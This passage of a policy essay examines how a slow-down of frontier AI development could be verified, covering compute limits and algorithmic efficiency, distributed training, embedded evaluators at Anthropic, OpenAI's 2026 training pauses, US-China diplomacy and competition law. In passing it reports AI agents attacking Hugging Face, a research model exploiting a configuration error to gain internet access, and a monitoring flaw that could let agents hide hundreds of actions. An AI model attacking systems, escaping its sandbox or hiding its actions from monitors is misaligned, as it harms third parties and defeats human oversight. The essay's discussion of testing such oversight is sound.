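| A training run stayed below a limit | Company records, interviews, evaluators on site | Secure logs on chips, records that are hard to forge |
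| Nobody is using a secret data centre | Whistleblowers, intelligence, tracing of chip sales | A complete chip register |
| A new model is not helping to build its successor | Evaluators with access to internal records | An agreed way to classify the work |

### How a fixed limit weakens

A perfectly enforced limit on training still allows more capable models each year, because developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, using models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If a law sets a limit L, then after t months a training run at the limit is worth as much as a run of

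L × 2^(t ÷ 8)

would have been on the day the law took effect. After two years, that is eight times the original limit.

| Time since the law took effect | Efficiency doubles every 8 months | Efficiency doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 times the limit | 8 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 years | 23 times | 512 times |

The same arithmetic applies to the draft treaty, whose limit is about a twentieth of the computing power OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. Efficiency has to double a little more than four times to make up that difference, which takes about 35 months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so by the time the institute published the draft in November 2025, a developer could probably have trained a model as good as GPT-4 within the limit. This helps explain why the draft would also ban some kinds of research.

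The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that each doubling takes 5 to 14 months, which means a gain of between 6 and about 150 times over three years. The rate may also have risen since 2023. In November 2026 the evaluation institute METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR measured test scores, which do not convert directly into training efficiency, so the four-month column is only an illustration. But if most of the extra progress comes from better methods, a cap on computing power is losing its effect faster than it did in 2023.

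Regulators could lower the limit as training requires less compute. To keep up with a doubling in training efficiency every eight months, they would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level after two years and a sixty-fourth after four. By then, a dozen H100s running for 39 days could exceed it, and inspectors would have to watch small university clusters as closely as they might now watch a data centre.

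Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Machines that train a model together normally exchange data constantly, which favours putting them in one building. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) showed that eight groups of machines could train small language models equally well while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method and machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens of text. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, or 6 per cent of the draft treaty's limit. A law can count linked sites together, as the American rule does, but inspectors would first have to notice the link. Splitting a secret project across sites would also require more buildings and more staff, and any of the staff might report it.

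A limit on training does not cover what happens when people run the finished model. One agent that Davidson and colleagues reviewed did much better by trying several approaches to each problem, at about 80 times the running cost. Few customers would pay that for every request, but a government or a company might pay it for an important attack or for research on the next model. A cap on the total number of chips would limit this kind of use, but it would also affect every other use.

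In his September essay, as quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei suggests limiting several "ingredients" of frontier models, including training compute, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Limits on all of them would be harder to get around than a single numerical limit, but only people inside a company could check whether it was using AI to improve AI.

### What evaluators inside companies can see

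The best evidence about such checks comes from METR's work at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR found a twofold acceleration compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI, but said this number was very uncertain.

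Nobody outside the company could have worked this out from released products. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with one of its models, and METR's was higher because it included models the public had not seen. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." An evaluator who can correct a company's account of how fast it is moving is useful to a regulator trying to slow it down.

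In quick polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR called the polls very weak evidence. When individuals work faster, the whole company does not speed up equally, since some of their work may have to wait for computing power or a colleague.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible. The second would also apply to a public regulator, but a government could address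 it by letting a second group of evaluators read the full evidence in confidence.

That study was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that these evaluators, six METR employees, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what was removed.

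Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits to the team. If the design includes the number of parameters, the team cannot use the simple formula for training operations and has to work from records of chip use instead. It could still check a limit on computing power if those records are complete.

Other arrangements are more limited. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and is talking to Hugging Face. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. But NDTV reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that they choose their own reviewers. This means a company that dislikes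 one evaluator's report can invite a different evaluator next time.

Short outside tests have already found faults in how AI companies monitor their own agents. METR lists a three-week test at Anthropic, published in March, and a similar one at OpenAI, published in October, which it carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both found new weaknesses, and one at OpenAI could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has since repaired all the faults that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Letting the same testers return to check the repairs would be an easy improvement.

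Evaluators who know company secrets become targets as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. A team that held details of unreleased models from several companies would be much more attractive to a spy than any one company's offices, so it would need correspondingly stronger security.

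### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives a second reason for the two-week pause, early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

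OpenAI's pause covered only part of its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It is unclear whether this included the large run it had held back in August.

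The pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice and survive commercially. But OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence that anyone can verify a pause. The company announced each one itself, after it had begun, and no outside body confirmed which jobs had stopped. Electricity records probably would not have shown this, because chips not training one model can be testing another. An evaluator with access to the company's list of computing jobs could have confirmed it fairly easily, and OpenAI's promised evaluators could do this next time.

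### Washington and Beijing

Companies may find it easier to slow down than governments will. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump has since supported outside audits, but the White House Accord he signed two weeks later sets no limit on speed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagreed with the call to slow down, while Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it.

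The Chinese response was hostile too. Alberto writes that President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", which would be unusually blunt for a head of state. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to restrain China's AI development, protect an American monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei wants democratic countries to keep their chip controls while asking China to agree to a slower pace, so Chinese officials can reasonably see the plan as a request to stay behind.

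The two governments have cooperated on a smaller matter, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September, during a Chinese state visit, and Amodei welcomes them in a footnote to the November essay. Such a hotline could have helped in a case like the Australian Medicare breach, where OpenAI took weeks to tell the government. But each side decides what to report, so neither can use the hotline to confirm the size of the other's training runs.

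The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. They checked compliance with that treaty largely through satellite images, in which they could count missile silos. Satellite images can also show a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a model or recommending films.

Amodei says that an agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability", or must be so limited that cheating "would not be militarily existential". Nobody can offer ironclad verifiability at present, so the second option deserves more attention. If China secretly ignored one 90-day waiting period, it would gain at most about three months. The United States could probably tolerate that once, but not several times in a row. Two governments that could not fully check each other might therefore start with an agreement covering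 one generation of models, and renew it only if both were satisfied.

### Competition law

American competition law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised each other to release fewer models, a customer could argue that they had agreed to sell less and charge more. The Indian Express reports that the idea of a joint slow-down has raised antitrust concerns inside the companies, and Amodei asks for antitrust waivers in his plan.

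The law allows a company to slow down by itself, as OpenAI did in August and as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model by six weeks. It also allows companies to lobby together for a law that would bind them all. If Congress then required a waiting period, companies would not need an agreement with their competitors.

A narrow waiver of competition law could let companies share safety test results and agree on a delay before using new models for research, while still forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. Senator Hawley's complaint that AI executives want an exemption from competition law is a good reason to keep the waiver narrow. If the government set the delay itself, no waiver would be needed, but officials would have to understand the research well enough to choose a sensible length.

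### Whether the lead would move elsewhere

Supporters can argue that a slow-down among large American developers is feasible now. There are only a few of them, the locations of their main offices and data centres are well known, and most of their chief executives have endorsed the idea. Evaluators already work inside one of these developers, and a law could require the others to admit them. Inspectors could read job lists and internal records without waiting for new chips. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slow-down to threaten the Western lead.

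Opponents answer that such a slow-down would only change who is ahead, and that the more carefully American companies obeyed it, the sooner a less careful developer would take the lead. They argue that a company that did not join would keep working, and so would Chinese developers, some of whom can smuggle or rent the chips they lack. Even if every chip control worked, better training methods would help Chinese developers catch up.

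A law could bind every large developer in the United States, so the objection is strongest for foreign ones. If Chinese developers make progress independently, an American delay of three months should bring them nearly three months closer. If they rely heavily on American models, by training on their answers or copying published methods, they would slow down too, and the gap would shrink by less. Anthropic's accusations of large-scale distillation suggest some dependence, although Anthropic is not a neutral source.

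Researchers could measure how much foreign developers catch up during a delay by tracking their lag before, during and after it. Anthropic's six-week delay is probably too short for this, since Epoch AI's estimate of Kimi K3's lag was uncertain by months. Several 90-day delays in a row would give a much clearer result. A law could require a review after the second delay and end the programme if foreign developers had gained nearly the full 180 days.

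Evaluators' ability to enforce a waiting period is easier to test. With a company's permission, a small group of its staff could secretly break the rule in agreed ways, for instance by having a new model work on its successor for a day and recording the work as routine maintenance. A regulator could then judge how far to rely on the evaluators by the share of these breaches they found. Evaluators who missed most of the breaches at a cooperative company would be unlikely to do better at an uncooperative one.
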